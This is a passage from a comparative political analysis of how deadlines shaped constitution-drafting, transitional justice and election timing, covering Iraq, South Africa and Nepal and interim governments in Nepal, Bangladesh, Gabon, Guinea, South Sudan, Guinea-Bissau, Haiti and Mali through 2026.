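The deadline most clearly damaged public consultation. The law required the assembly to receive proposals from citizens while it wrote the draft, and a new outreach unit had about eight weeks to collect them. By 15 August the unit had received about 150,000 submissions, but only about 10,000 came from Sunni Arab areas, all from Fallujah. It could not circulate a report to the committee before 13 August, by which time the parties had already settled much of the text. This was rush in the strict sense, although violence and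 a late start also hindered the unit.

Nationally, 78.59 percent of voters approved the constitution, according to RFE/RL. The results by province, which come from Morrow and from Electoral Geography's *Iraq. Referendum 2005*, were much less even:

| Province | Share voting no |
|---|---|
| Anbar | 97% |
| Salahaddin | 82% |
| Nineveh | 55% |
| Diyala | 49% |
| Baghdad | 22% |
| Babil | 5% |
| Basra | 4% |
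| Erbil | Under 1% |

More than two-thirds of voters in Anbar and Salahaddin, both mainly Sunni Arab, rejected the constitution, so opponents needed one more province. Feldman and Martinez calculate that a shift of 83,283 votes in Nineveh would have defeated it. IWPR's *Iraqi Voters Approve Constitution* reports that neither Nineveh nor Diyala came close to the threshold, and quotes a student in Baghdad who suspected fraud. The electoral commission had audited some unusually high "yes" votes. Carina Perelli, the United Nations' head of electoral assistance, called the results accurate, according to JURIST's *UN certifies Iraqi constitution referendum results* (2005).

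### Whether six more months would have helped Iraq

Morrow thinks the extension would have produced a better result. In June and July he saw influential Sunni Arabs growing more open to some forms of federalism, and they firmly rejected it only after the committee had stopped work. Many Sunni Arabs believed that federalism meant breaking up the country. Shia opinion had been similar a year earlier and had changed over several months of discussion. But Morrow concedes that the two sides might never have agreed on whether Shia provinces in the oil-rich south could form their own region.

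According to Feldman and Martinez, American officials wanted to keep the date because they believed that senior politicians would not bargain seriously until a deadline was close, so an extension would only postpone the real talks. The officials also thought an extension would delay the December election and keep Sunni Arabs out of parliament for longer. Sunni Arabs voted in record numbers that December. None of these writers was neutral. Morrow worked with the Iraqi negotiators that summer for the United States Institute of Peace, and Martinez was advising the American ambassador. Feldman had publicly criticised the decision to refuse more time.

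The officials were right that the deadline made leaders bargain, as deadlines did for players in the laboratory experiments. But the leaders who already had a majority saved time by leaving out the people hardest to persuade. There is strong evidence that the deadline reduced consultation, but much weaker evidence that Sunni Arabs would have accepted a constitution in February 2006. Morrow, in *Deconstituting Mesopotamia*, later described the text as confirming a break-up into regions that was already well advanced, and a longer drafting period might not have reversed that.

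A deadline pushes negotiators to compromise only if they want to avoid the penalty for missing it. Under Article 61 the penalty was new elections, and this made the talks harder. Some Kurdish and Shia negotiators privately accused the Sunni Arab members of wanting the assembly to fail, because new elections would give Sunni Arabs more seats. Whether or not the accusation was true, Article 61 gave the Sunni Arab members that incentive.

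Days before the referendum, negotiators won over some Sunni Arabs by promising that the next parliament would set up a commission to propose amendments, which could then pass by an easier procedure. The commission had its four-month mandate extended to a year but passed that deadline without proposing any amendments, according to Kfoury, in *The Struggle for Iraq's Constitution*. It faced no penalty for being late.

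### South Africa, 1994 to 1996

In South Africa, negotiators settled the most dangerous questions before they began writing the permanent constitution. The white minority government and the African National Congress (ANC) had been negotiating, with interruptions, since 1990. In April 1993 a white extremist murdered Chris Hani, a popular ANC ally who led the Communist Party, and many people feared a wider war. Within months the negotiators set the first democratic election for 27 April 1994. That deadline probably helped to force their agreement on an interim constitution in November 1993.

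South Africa's interim constitution listed 34 principles that the permanent one had to respect, on matters such as fundamental rights, independent courts and the powers of provinces. White politicians and other minorities could let an elected majority write the permanent text because they already knew the limits on what it could say.

South Africa's two houses of parliament, sitting together as a Constitutional Assembly of 490 members, had two years from May 1994 to pass a constitution by a two-thirds majority. The ANC had 312 seats, 15 short of two-thirds. If a draft won only a simple majority, a panel of experts would have 30 days to suggest changes. If the draft still fell short, a simple majority could put a text to a referendum, where it would need 60 percent of the vote. A failed referendum or a missed deadline would lead to a new election and one more year of drafting.

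These rules gave both sides reasons to settle. The ANC had won nearly 63 percent of the vote in 1994, so the smaller parties could easily lose a referendum. The ANC could not be sure of reaching 60 percent again, and a campaign would have revived the divisions the party was trying to calm.

The politicians still left the hardest issues to the end. In the final weeks they argued about property rights, single-language schools and whether employers could lock out striking workers. They bargained through the last night, and the assembly passed the text on 8 May 1996 by 421 votes to 2, right at the end of the two years. Inkatha, a mainly Zulu party that wanted strong provinces, had walked out in 1995 and took no part.

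The new Constitutional Court then compared the text with the 34 principles and in September refused to certify it. The judges found, among other faults, that the text gave the provinces substantially less power than the interim constitution had given them, made the bill of rights too easy to amend, and did too little to protect the independence of public watchdogs. The assembly passed a corrected version in October, and the court certified it on 4 December.

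It isn't clear that haste caused the faults. The ANC had long preferred a strong central government, so it may have weakened the provinces deliberately. But the court could correct the text whatever the cause. Its ruling met part of Inkatha's demand for stronger provinces, although Inkatha had boycotted the drafting. The interim constitution stayed in force during the correction, so the country still had a legal government during the extra seven months.

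### Nepal, 2008 to 2015

Nepal's parties agreed to elect a constituent assembly before they agreed on what kind of state it should design. Alihodžić and colleagues report that federalism entered the interim constitution only after a 2007 uprising in the Madhesh, the country's southern plains. Many people found the idea unfamiliar, and the parties disputed what it meant.

Nepal's 601-member assembly met for the first time on 28 May 2008 and abolished the monarchy the same day. It had two years to write a constitution. Its members could not agree on how to draw provinces, how to elect parliament, or how to divide power between a president and a prime minister.

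The interim constitution let the assembly extend its term by at most six months, and only in a state of emergency. Members instead amended it to add a year in May 2010, then three months twice, then six months. In November 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that the six-month extension had to be the last. The government sought another in May 2012, but the court blocked it, and the assembly's term ended at midnight on 27 May without a vote on a constitution.

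The politicians lost almost nothing from the early extensions, since they kept their seats and could hope for better terms later. The court eventually enforced the limit, but it had no power to settle the argument about provinces. Nepal then went without a parliament until a second assembly took office in January 2014. The first assembly's term had still brought some progress. The Maoist rebels finished disarming in November 2011, and Alihodžić and colleagues credit the assembly with defining key principles that the eventual constitution followed.

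The second assembly missed its own target of January 2015. In April an earthquake killed nearly 9,000 people, and by June the three largest parties and a smaller one from the plains had made a deal to finish the constitution quickly. The three largest parties settled the provincial boundaries that August. Protesters in the plains said the new map would divide their communities and leave them underrepresented, and more than 40 people died in the unrest. Most parties from the plains boycotted the final vote. The constitution took effect on 20 September 2015, and parliament amended it four months later to meet some of the protesters' demands.

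Even after seven years of delay, Nepal's parties had not resolved the question of provinces. When the earthquake created pressure to finish, the largest parties rushed to settle it among themselves and left out one of the groups with the strongest objections.

### Principles, extensions and referees

| | Iraq | South Africa | Nepal's first assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from election to deadline | 28 weeks | Two years | Two years |
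| Prior agreement | An interim constitution that most Sunni Arab leaders had not helped to write | 34 binding principles | An elected assembly, but no agreed form of federalism |
| Extra time | One extension of six months, unused | Time to correct the text after the court refused it | Four extensions by amendment |
| Outside check | Voters, with a veto for three provinces | A court that judged the content | A court that judged only the length of the term |
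| Outcome | Text 13 days late, rejected by most Sunni Arabs | Text on time, certified after corrections | No text |

Prior agreement matters most when it includes the people who could later wreck the result. Iraq's interim constitution gave the Shia and Kurdish parties a common starting point, and they reused much of it in 2005, but the Sunni Arab negotiators had taken no part in the talks that produced it. In South Africa, the constitutional principles came out of years of bargaining between the main opponents.

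An extension also has to be available when people realise they need it. Iraq's negotiators had to request theirs by 1 August, a week before senior leaders began to bargain seriously, and the only option was six months, though Hamoudi had wanted one. A better rule might have allowed a shorter extension at any time before the deadline, provided the negotiators listed their unfinished tasks. Nepal's politicians had the opposite problem, because they could grant themselves more time without showing what they would do with it.

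An outside check helps most if it can review the constitution's text as well as whether the deadline was met. Iraq's three-province veto let voters reject the whole draft but not send back individual clauses. South Africa's Constitutional Court could list specific faults, and the assembly needed only about five weeks to fix them.

We can't tell from three countries which of these features mattered most. South Africa also had stronger state institutions than Iraq, no foreign army following its own political timetable, and a dominant party that wanted to finish. The comparison still supports Alihodžić and colleagues' advice to settle the main principles before announcing a date.

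### Trials before or after institutions

After a dictatorship or a civil war, governments may prosecute abusers, set up truth commissions, pay reparations to victims, or remove officials with bad records (vetting). Together, these measures are called transitional justice. An interim authority that has promised to leave may want to complete them first because it does not trust its successor to do so. In Bangladesh, for example, a tribunal convicted Sheikh Hasina under the interim government, before the country voted.

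Jack Snyder, who also warned against early elections, makes a similar argument about justice with Leslie Vinjamuri in *Trials and Errors* (2003). They note that the people who most deserve prosecution often still command soldiers, and that prosecuting them gives them a reason to keep fighting or hold on to power. If the state cannot arrest them or protect witnesses, the trial fails and discredits the law. Snyder and Vinjamuri therefore advise new governments to bargain with dangerous opponents first, offering an amnesty if necessary, and to rely on trials once institutions can enforce the verdicts.

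A survey of 32 civil wars found that trials had done little to prevent further abuses, except where institutions were already fairly strong. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which the United Nations set up in 1993, did not deter the massacre at Srebrenica in 1995. However, strong institutions make trials easier and also reduce abuses on their own, so the survey cannot isolate the effect of timing. *The Impact of Human Rights Trials in Latin America* (Kathryn Sikkink and Carrie Booth Walling, 2007) found no sign that trials there had undermined democracy or caused new conflict.

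Argentina offers evidence for both views. In December 1986, three years after military rule ended, its Congress gave the courts 60 days to bring any new charges over the dictatorship's crimes. President Raúl Alfonsín's government hoped that ending the prosecutions would calm the army. But judges worked through their summer holiday and charged hundreds of officers before the deadline. In April 1987 one officer refused to appear in court, and soldiers mutinied in support of him and others. Congress soon passed a second law exempting most lower-ranking officers from prosecution. The deadline had concentrated the charges into a few weeks and probably made the confrontation worse. But democracy survived, the Supreme Court struck down both the deadline law and the exemption law in 2005, and courts have since convicted more than a thousand people.

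This long history resembles a pattern in *Transitional Justice in Balance* (2010), by Tricia Olsen, Leigh Payne and Andrew Reiter. They compared changes in democracy and human rights after transitions, using data on 161 countries from 1970 to 2007. Neither trials nor amnesties had a clear benefit on their own, and truth commissions alone were associated with worse human rights. Countries did better when they combined trials with amnesties, with or without a truth commission. They interpret this to mean that amnesties protect stability while trials provide accountability.

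A government can combine amnesties and trials by granting an amnesty now and prosecuting later, or by sparing ordinary soldiers and trying their commanders. The findings therefore weaken the case for completing all trials before an election, but they do not show how long it is best to wait. They also cannot show what effect announcing a date has, because the data cover the measures countries used rather than what they had promised.

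Kenya tried to use an outside court to enforce a deadline for setting up a special tribunal. After election violence killed more than 1,000 people in 2007 and 2008, an official inquiry under the judge Philip Waki gave politicians a short timetable to create the tribunal. If they failed, a sealed list of suspects would go to the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. In February 2009 parliament voted down the bill for the tribunal, partly because some members preferred the distant court in The Hague. As in Iraq, the penalty did not sway everyone whose vote was needed. Kofi Annan, who was holding the list, allowed more time and then gave it to the prosecutor that July. The cases against the most prominent suspects later collapsed.

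A rigid date can also end an inquiry too soon. The statute of the Iraqi tribunal that tried Saddam Hussein required executions within 30 days of a final judgment. On 26 December 2006, judges upheld his death sentence for killings in the town of Dujail, and the government hanged him four days later. He was still on trial for the Anfal campaign, in which his forces had killed tens of thousands of Kurds, and the court never reached a verdict on him in that case.

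Iraq's vetting of officials shows that acting early can do harm even without a deadline. In May 2003, within weeks of the invasion, the American occupation authority barred senior members of Saddam's Baath Party from government jobs. It judged people largely by party rank, because no institution was ready to examine tens of thousands of individual records. The purge removed experienced officials and convinced many Sunni Arabs that the new order was against them. Their resentment made the 2005 constitutional talks harder.

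### Truth commissions that ran late

South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission began work in December 1995 with 18 months to finish and the option of six more. Parliament gave it extra time, and it delivered its main report in October 1998. By then it had taken statements from about 21,000 people and held public hearings across the country. A separate committee took until 2001 to process more than 7,000 applications for amnesty, and the last two volumes of the report appeared in 2003.

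For perpetrators, the most important date was the deadline for amnesty applications, which parliament moved from December 1996 into 1997. Anyone who wanted protection from prosecution had to apply in time and disclose the whole truth. The threat of prosecution was credible at first, because a court had recently sentenced Eugene de Kock, the commander of a police death squad, to life in prison. After the commission closed, the state prosecuted very few of those who had been refused amnesty or had never applied. It paid each recognised victim a single sum of 30,000 rand, much less than the commission had recommended. The extra time produced a fuller record, but later governments largely failed to keep the promises that depended on them.

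In Nepal's peace accord of November 2006, the government and the Maoists promised to publish within 60 days the names of people who had been killed or had disappeared. They missed that deadline, and the government didn't appoint a truth commission and a separate commission on disappearances until February 2015. Each had a two-year mandate.

Governments extended those mandates repeatedly. By the time the last commissioners left in 2022, the two bodies had received more than 60,000 complaints, but their work had led to no prosecutions. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2015 that the law could not allow amnesties for serious abuses, but parliament did not amend it until 2024. In the meantime, former Maoist commanders and their old opponents took turns in government, and both had reason to avoid investigations.

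Before South Africa's commission began, the country's main political parties had already agreed to offer amnesty in exchange for the truth. Nepal's commissioners had no such agreement to apply, and each one-year extension passed without one. In May 2025 the government appointed new commissioners to work on the same complaints.

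## What happened to interim governments that kept or missed their dates

The government that appointed those commissioners fell four months later. On 8 September 2025 Nepal's security forces killed 19 people at a protest against corruption and a ban on social media. Crowds burned state buildings and party offices the next day, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned. Jamhoor's *A generational change in Nepali politics* puts the deaths over the two days at 76. Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, took over with a mandate to hold elections within six months, and the president set the vote for 5 March 2026.

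Karki was one of several interim leaders whose promised dates fell in 2025 or 2026. These recent cases are some of the best evidence on what happens when a government keeps or breaks such a promise, because the statistical studies don't account for promises. But there are only a few of them, and the countries differ in many ways besides their dates.

### Nepal's six months

Protesters had backed Karki partly through an informal poll of thousands on the chat platform Discord, but Oli's party and its former coalition partner, the Nepali Congress, wanted the president to restore the dissolved parliament instead of holding an election. Phuyal (2026), in *Nepal's Interim Govt Led By Sushila Karki On Path To Mar 5*, reports that Oli's party changed course around the new year, after the government lifted a travel ban on him. Once Oli had agreed to stand, most doubts about a timely vote disappeared.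 The date held partly because Karki persuaded the people she had replaced to run in the election.

She also kept her government's task small. Several groups of young protesters wanted more than an election, but officials persuaded them to follow the 2015 constitution. Another campaign threatened an indefinite strike unless Nepal held referendums on restoring the monarchy and the Hindu state. Officials told its leaders to contest the election and try to win a two-thirds majority. Because the election date was near and credible, the government could tell groups to pursue demands it had no mandate to meet through the election.

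Karki asked ministers who planned to stand for parliament to resign first. The energy minister did, but two others who seemed likely to run were still in office on 10 January. Security was a bigger worry, because thousands of prisoners had escaped during the September riots and looters had taken hundreds of guns from the security forces. The home minister said that most of the prisoners were back and the guns recovered.

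Nepal voted on 5 March as planned. The Rastriya Swatantra Party, founded in 2022, won 182 of the 275 seats. Its candidate for prime minister, Balendra Shah, a rapper and former mayor of Kathmandu, beat Oli in Oli's own constituency and took office on 27 March. Critics of early elections expect a short timetable to favour established organisations. That did not happen in Nepal, although Shah was already famous and his party was more than three years old.

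The interim government left the difficult task of prosecutions over the September killings to its successor. A commission on the killings delivered its report days after the election, and Karki's government refused to publish it. Someone leaked the full text, which recommended investigating and prosecuting Oli and his home minister. Shah's government detained both men the day after he took office, without an arrest warrant signed by a judge, according to Jamhoor. Most Nepalis seemed to approve. Leaving prosecutions to an elected government gave them a democratic mandate, but it also put them under the control of a politician who had just campaigned against one of the accused and called him a terrorist.

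### Bangladesh's moving date

Muhammad Yunus took office in Bangladesh in August 2024 without naming a date. The following month he said only that his government would stay as long as people wanted it to, according to ABC News' *Bangladesh opposition party rallies to demand a new election*. The Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP) first demanded a vote within three months, then accepted a somewhat longer wait. A group of newspaper editors thought Yunus should stay at least two years to finish his reforms.

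Yunus narrowed the range in stages. In December 2024 he spoke of an election between late 2025 and mid-2026, and in June 2025 he chose the first half of April 2026. A week later he met the BNP's leader, Tarique Rahman, in London, and their joint statement allowed for a February vote if all preparations were finished in time. *Yunus confirms February election plan, but offers no date* (2025) reports that on 5 August, the first anniversary of Sheikh Hasina's fall, Yunus dropped the condition and announced a February election.

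Each party's view on timing matched its prospects. GIGA (2025), a German research institute, cites a poll that put the BNP on 41.7 percent and the Islamist party Jamaat-e-Islami on 31.6 percent. The BNP wanted an early vote. Jamaat was still waiting for the Supreme Court to decide whether it could stand, and the new party founded by student leaders still had to build an organisation, so both were content to see reforms finished first. The BNP argued that an unelected government should not bind an elected one. This suited the BNP, which expected to win, but it is a serious argument, and IFIT gives interim governments similar advice.

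Some of Yunus's advisers had suggested a five-year term, so the BNP had reason to treat a vague promise as a threat, and naming a month settled part of the dispute. The army chief's promise to back the government for 18 months would also run out in February 2026. It is impossible to tell how much this influenced Yunus, but he would have had less protection if he had stayed much longer.

Later in August the Election Commission divided the preparations into 24 areas and 207 steps, each with its own deadline (The Financial Express' *EC unveils election roadmap for early February voting*), which is the kind of plan Buril recommends. It planned to redraw constituencies by 15 September, finish revising the election laws by the end of that month, and publish the final voter list and have the ballot boxes ready by 30 November.

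The reforms were harder to schedule. A commission chaired by Yunus took 166 proposals to more than 30 parties, picked out 19 main subjects, and reached agreement on most of them after 23 days of talks, with some dissent. Bangladeshis approved the resulting charter in a referendum on 12 February 2026. In the election held the same day, the BNP won a large majority, and Rahman became prime minister. The single ballot question covered many constitutional changes, so voters could not accept some and reject others. More time might have allowed separate questions, but a later referendum would have depended on a BNP government that disliked parts of the charter.

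Meanwhile, in November 2025, a tribunal sentenced Hasina to death in her absence for her part in the 2024 killings. The interim government had also banned all political activity by her party, the Awami League, until the cases against it ended. GIGA notes that the party used to win around 35 percent of the vote in competitive elections. It had surely lost many of those voters by 2026. Yunus kept his promise about the date and left office, which answers the charge that he wanted to cling to power, but not the complaint of the party's remaining supporters, who could not vote for it.

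### Gabon and Guinea, where the ruler won

Karki and Yunus did not stand in the elections they organised. In Gabon and Guinea the coup leaders did, and both won easily.

General Brice Oligui Nguema overthrew President Ali Bongo in August 2023, ending more than half a century of rule by one family. His government proposed elections for August 2025 and then brought them forward. The transition charter barred many interim officials from standing, but not Oligui Nguema. On 12 April 2025 he won about 95 percent of the vote. His main opponent, Bongo's last prime minister, received about 3 percent.

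In Guinea, Colonel Mamadi Doumbouya took power in September 2021. His charter barred him and every other member of the transitional authorities from running. In October 2022 he agreed with ECOWAS on a 24-month transition that should have ended by the close of 2024, but he missed that deadline. A new constitution, approved by referendum in September 2025, no longer contained the ban. The election took place on 28 December 2025, the last date he had set. Doumbouya broke his promise not to run and won about 87 percent of the vote, while two of the country's best-known opposition politicians were in exile.

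A ruler who can stand and expects to win has good reason to hold the election on time, or even early. Oligui Nguema gained by holding the vote while he was still popular for removing the Bongos. The assumption in the Bayes example of a missed date, that rulers who want to stay usually miss their dates, does not fit such rulers. They give up much more by promising not to stand than by promising to hold a vote, and outsiders who check only whether the vote is on time will miss this.

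Foreign governments paid most attention to election dates. Under the African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance, people who carry out a coup may not stand in the election that restores constitutional order. The African Union nevertheless lifted its suspension of Gabon less than three weeks after Oligui Nguema's victory, and ECOWAS lifted its sanctions on Guinea early in 2026. In both countries, the election brought foreign recognition to the man who already held power. The votes were not worthless, since many people in Gabon had celebrated the coup and Oligui Nguema might have won a fully open contest too. But his 95 percent result does not show how much genuine support he had, because he had controlled the state, its money and its broadcasters for the previous 19 months.

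### South Sudan's fourth date

South Sudan's leaders moved the country's first election from December 2022 to December 2024, and then to December 2026. *South Sudan delays polls to 2026, extends transitional government* (The EastAfrican, 2024) collected reactions to the second delay. One man, Daniel Danis, offered to bet that there would be another extension in two years' time unless something drastic happened.

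South Sudanese officials said in 2024 that they needed the two years to finish a permanent constitution, a census and the registration of parties. By July 2026 the constitution and census were still unfinished, and the leaders amended the peace agreement to leave both to an elected government. Lasuba (2026), in *South Sudan's constitutional shortcut to elections*, asks why they found it easier to change the rules of the transition than to carry them out. The government had a reasonable case that another delay would damage trust, but it had justified the previous delay by the need for the same constitution and census that it now said the country could vote without.

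On 14 November 2026, the day voter registration was due to begin, South Sudan's electoral commission posted a timetable on social media that moved polling day from 22 December 2026 to 11 February 2027. The commission gave no reason, according to ABC News' *South Sudan postpones first national elections again, to February 2027* (2026).

The commission's chairman, Gabriel Bol Deng, defended the change ten days later. *NEC defends election timeline adjustment as necessary to ensure credible polls* (Lasuba, 2026) reports his figures of 58 days for registration and related work, 51 for nominating candidates and 45 for the campaign, which add up to 154 days. Bol Deng also said the commission needed 115 days and had only 40, so he may have expected some steps to overlap. He added that it still lacked the names of the parties' candidates and the logos for the ballot papers.

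If he was right, the new date is also too early. Forty days before 22 December is 12 November, and 11 February is 91 days after that. The commission can meet its new deadline only by overlapping or shortening steps that its chairman described as necessary. It allowed 15 days for registration, then added seven because of logistical problems and centres it had not covered properly (Radio Generation's *South Sudan extends voter registration deadline to December 5*). In practice, a date causes rush when officials lose months they could have used to prepare and then squeeze the remaining work into the time left.

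Independent evidence indicates that South Sudan was not ready to hold an election. In late October a coalition of civil society groups said the country could not hold a credible vote in the time remaining. The United Nations Commission on Human Rights in South Sudan had found that the country lacked the safeguards for a peaceful vote, according to Reuters' *South Sudan delays election to February 11 2027*. The locations of the registration centres were still unpublished on the day registration was supposed to start. Two ruling party delegates had been killed that week on their way home from the party's primaries.

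The government was responsible for some of this. The Rio Times' *South Sudan Voter Signup Ends 28 November* (2026) reports that by March the commission had received 4 percent of the budget it had requested, and that President Salva Kiir replaced its chairman in September. An automated newsroom produces the outlet's coverage of South Sudan, so these details need confirmation. If they are right, the government withheld the money in spring and could then truthfully say in autumn that it was not ready.

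Several opposition groups objected to the delay. The National Alliance of Political Parties gave the commission 72 hours to restore the old date, then went to court in Juba on 23 November (Atem (2026), *Political alliance takes revised electoral timeline dispute to court*). Its leader, who wants to run for president, complained that the postponement violated the constitution. The commission relied on a clause in the elections act that lets it move the timetable in an emergency, after a natural disaster, or in other circumstances that it considers likely to prevent a credible election. Bol Deng accepted that there was no nationwide emergency or disaster, which left only the third ground, where the commission judges its own readiness. The Rio Times' *South Sudan Election Chief Defends Delay* (2026) reported no hearing date or ruling as of 30 November.

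An election in December would probably have kept Kiir in office, and the delay keeps him there too. His main rival, Riek Machar, is on trial for treason and murder, charges he denies. In September 2026 a caretaker administration replaced the unity government that the peace agreement had created. The ruling party was already choosing candidates while most other parties were doing little. The head of the United Nations mission, Anita Kiki Gbeho, told the Security Council that elections could not replace political dialogue and continued work on the peace agreement. That also applies to an election in February.

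### Guinea-Bissau's new tasks

General Horta Inta-a's two-year postponement in Guinea-Bissau looks worse than South Sudan's on almost every point. He announced it on the first anniversary of his coup, and the new date is the coup's third anniversary.

In a television address that evening, he said the extra time was for a new nationwide electoral census and the country's first municipal elections. The census was needed, he said, because constituencies would fall from 29 to 12 and parliamentary seats from 102 to 65 (Africanews' *Guinea-Bissau's military government defends postponement of elections* (2026)). These are real tasks, and mapping new constituencies takes time, but the junta had created much of the work itself. It held a referendum in August on a constitution that gave the president more power and cut the size of parliament, and the opposition called for a boycott.

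That referendum also weakens the claim that conditions were too poor for a vote, because the authorities organised it nationwide less than four months before the election date they then abandoned. A referendum is simpler than an election, since it has no candidates and uses the same ballot paper everywhere. Still, a lack of materials alone does not easily explain why the authorities could hold a referendum in August but said they could not hold an election in December.

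The timing of other decisions adds to the doubt. In October, after the ousted president, Umaro Sissoco Embaló, said he would run in December, the junta barred him from returning to the country, citing security. That month the prime minister also announced that the conditions for the vote were not in place, but he suggested no other date (allAfrica's *Guinea-Bissau Junta Pushes Elections to 2028, Extending Rule By Two Years*). Many observers had suspected Embaló of arranging the coup, so the ban may show that the soldiers had since broken with him, but it also removed a candidate they might have had to face.

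ECOWAS objected to the "unilateral decision" to extend a one-year transition to three years and asked for guarantees of political freedoms, according to Infobae's *La CEDEAO expresa su "preocupación" por la extensión unilateral de la transición* (2026). It wanted the junta to agree on a new road map with Senegal, the mediator, and with groups inside the country (Xinhua). A ruler who lacks only materials should welcome the offer of help with money and logistics and accept an earlier date. If Inta-a takes the help but keeps November 2028, his stated reasons will look much weaker. By early December he had not shortened the timetable.

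### Haiti's calendars and Mali's open mandate

Few people dispute that Haiti missed its election dates because armed gangs control most of the capital and the state has had no elected president since assassins killed Jovenel Moïse in 2021. After the vote promised for November 2025 and the one planned for August 2026 both failed to take place, the electoral council settled on 13 December 2026.

Haiti's electoral council kept the first round on 13 December for as long as it could by moving the earlier steps. The electoral decree required political organisations to register 30,000 members, which took longer than expected. In September the council rearranged its calendar but kept that date (Le Nouvelliste's *Le CEP modifie le calendrier électoral et maintient le 13 décembre* (2026)). At the end of October it moved the vote to 18 July 2027 (RFI's *Haïti*). On 1 December it revised the calendar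 again, after giving candidates ten more days to complete their files (Le Nouvelliste's *Le CEP modifie le calendrier électoral…* (2026)).

Some of these delays came from paperwork that the authorities required. The Rio Times' *Haiti Bloc Doubts the Vote but Keeps Running* (2026), another automated article, reports one political group's complaint that its candidates had waited two months for the police certificates they needed to file. The group said it had lost confidence in the process but would stay in the race. The council lost some credibility with each delay, and the parties kept running because they had no other way to gain power.

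Haiti's presidential council, which had promised the first of these elections, dissolved when its mandate ran out in February 2026 and left the prime minister in charge. Its members kept their promise to step down on that date, although nobody had elected a successor. They could not keep their separate promise to hold an election by then, because that required control of the streets.

Mali's military rulers missed two deadlines for ending their transition and are no longer bound by one. After the coup of August 2020, they agreed to an 18-month transition. A second coup followed in May 2021, and the junta then proposed to stay for up to five more years. In January 2022 ECOWAS closed its members' borders with Mali and froze the country's assets at the regional central bank. Under this pressure the junta promised to finish the transition by March 2024, and ECOWAS lifted the sanctions in July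 2022, but the junta never held the election. Mali left ECOWAS in January 2025. The junta dissolved all political parties that May, and its leader, Assimi Goïta, received a renewable mandate in July.

Outside pressure did change Goïta's behaviour for a while, since he made a promise in order to end it. But ECOWAS gave up most of its leverage when he made the promise, almost two years before he was due to keep it. Lifting the sanctions in stages, as he completed steps on the road map, would have given him more to lose by stopping.

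### When "not ready" is both true and convenient

| | First promise | What happened by early December 2026 | Who took or kept power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepal | Vote within six months | Voted on the set day, March 2026 | A party from outside the interim government |
| Bangladesh | No date at first, then a range | Voted in February 2026, within the range | The BNP, which had pressed for an early vote |
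| Gabon | Vote in August 2025 | Voted four months early | The coup leader |
| Guinea | Transition over by the end of 2024 | Voted a year late | The coup leader |
| South Sudan | Vote in December 2022 | Moved to February 2027 | The sitting president |
| Guinea-Bissau | One-year transition | Moved to November 2028 | The junta |
| Haiti | Vote in November 2025 | Moved to July 2027 | An unelected prime minister |
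| Mali | 18-month transition from 2020 | Open-ended mandate since 2025 | The junta |

An interim ruler may welcome a delay even when the country really is unready for an election, so an incomplete voter register does not rule out bad faith. His behavior before the deadline is better evidence. A sincere government funds its electoral commission early, reports problems when they appear, avoids adding new tasks, and asks for roughly as much time as the unfinished work requires.

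The three elections due in December 2026 differ sharply on that last point. South Sudan's commission asked for 51 more days, Haiti's council for 217 and Guinea-Bissau's junta for 721, although Haiti's capital is by far the least secure of the three. South Sudan's delay seems too short for the work its commission described, and Guinea-Bissau's seems too long. Haitians learned of the change more than six weeks before the vote was due, while people in Guinea-Bissau learned only ten days before, though their prime minister had hinted at it in October.

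None of these signs is decisive. Kiir's officials asked for a short delay, but it was their fourth date, and a ruler can stay in power for a decade by asking for a few months at a time. A long delay can also be in good faith, as Mozambique's was.

The successes are just as hard to interpret, because much of the difference between the top and bottom of the table may come from who was in charge. Nepal and Bangladesh had working civil services, no civil war, and armies willing to let civilians govern. Their interim leaders were a retired judge and an elderly Nobel laureate with no party. They might have held elections and left even without naming a date in advance. In Mali and Guinea-Bissau, the dates were set by soldiers who had seized power and would have been hard to remove with or without a date.

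Bangladesh offers some evidence that setting a date helped. Yunus started without one, and parties fought over his intentions. The dispute over timing eased after he and the BNP agreed on a February election. Officials then had a fixed day to plan for, and they met it. Nepal's case is similar but weaker evidence, because it had a date from the start and we can't know how the parties would have behaved without one.

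### What the polls can and cannot show

Bangladesh also has the best opinion data. Researchers at BRAC University in Dhaka asked people to score the interim government out of 100. The average was 75 in August 2024, 68 that October and 63 in July 2025. Yunus had named no election date before the first two surveys, and by the third he had announced April and accepted that February was possible. If naming a date raised support, it did not raise it enough to reverse the decline. New governments usually lose popularity as everyday problems disappoint people, so the score might have fallen further without the announcement.

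After Yunus confirmed the February election date, a survey for the International Republican Institute, an American pro-democracy organisation, found that about 70 percent of respondents approved of the interim government. The question differed from the one used in the BRAC surveys, so the results cannot be read as a single trend. Together they suggest that support stayed fairly high throughout, with and without a date. GIGA thought that Yunus found it harder to keep people interested in reform once he outlined the election timetable, but gave no figures.

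Polls from Mali suggest that missing a date does not always destroy support. Surveys for the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, a German political foundation, found large majorities satisfied with the transition even after the junta had missed its first deadline. Many Malians blamed the old politicians for the war and cared more about security than about elections. Others may have been afraid to criticise soldiers to an interviewer, and pollsters could not safely reach the areas that jihadist groups controlled.

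No published polls from South Sudan, Guinea-Bissau or Haiti seem to have asked the same question before and after a postponement. The comments The EastAfrican collected in 2024 were angry, but they came from a handful of people, several of them on social media. Karki's Discord poll is no better a measure of national opinion, because anyone could join and most older or rural Nepalis did not. Shah's landslide shows what voters wanted next, but it is weak evidence of how they judged Karki, who had organised the vote.

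Rulers fill this gap with their own interpretations. In his address postponing the election, Inta-a praised the people of Guinea-Bissau for a year of "civility and respect for the authorities", according to Africanews. People may have stayed quiet because they accepted his government, expected it to leave in December, or were afraid of it. If they were waiting for December, the postponement removed their reason for staying quiet.

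## Deadlines in drug approval, spaceflight, climate targets and AI law

Interim governments seldom leave records that show how a promised date affected the quality of their work. Drug regulators do, because they log the day of every approval and can later see which drugs harmed patients. Investigators have also examined how a launch date contributed to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, and researchers have tracked what happened to companies' climate targets. European Union lawmakers recently postponed AI rules because preparations were late. None of these organisations was trying to keep control of a country, so bad faith is less likely to explain how they acted as a deadline approached.

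### Drug reviews

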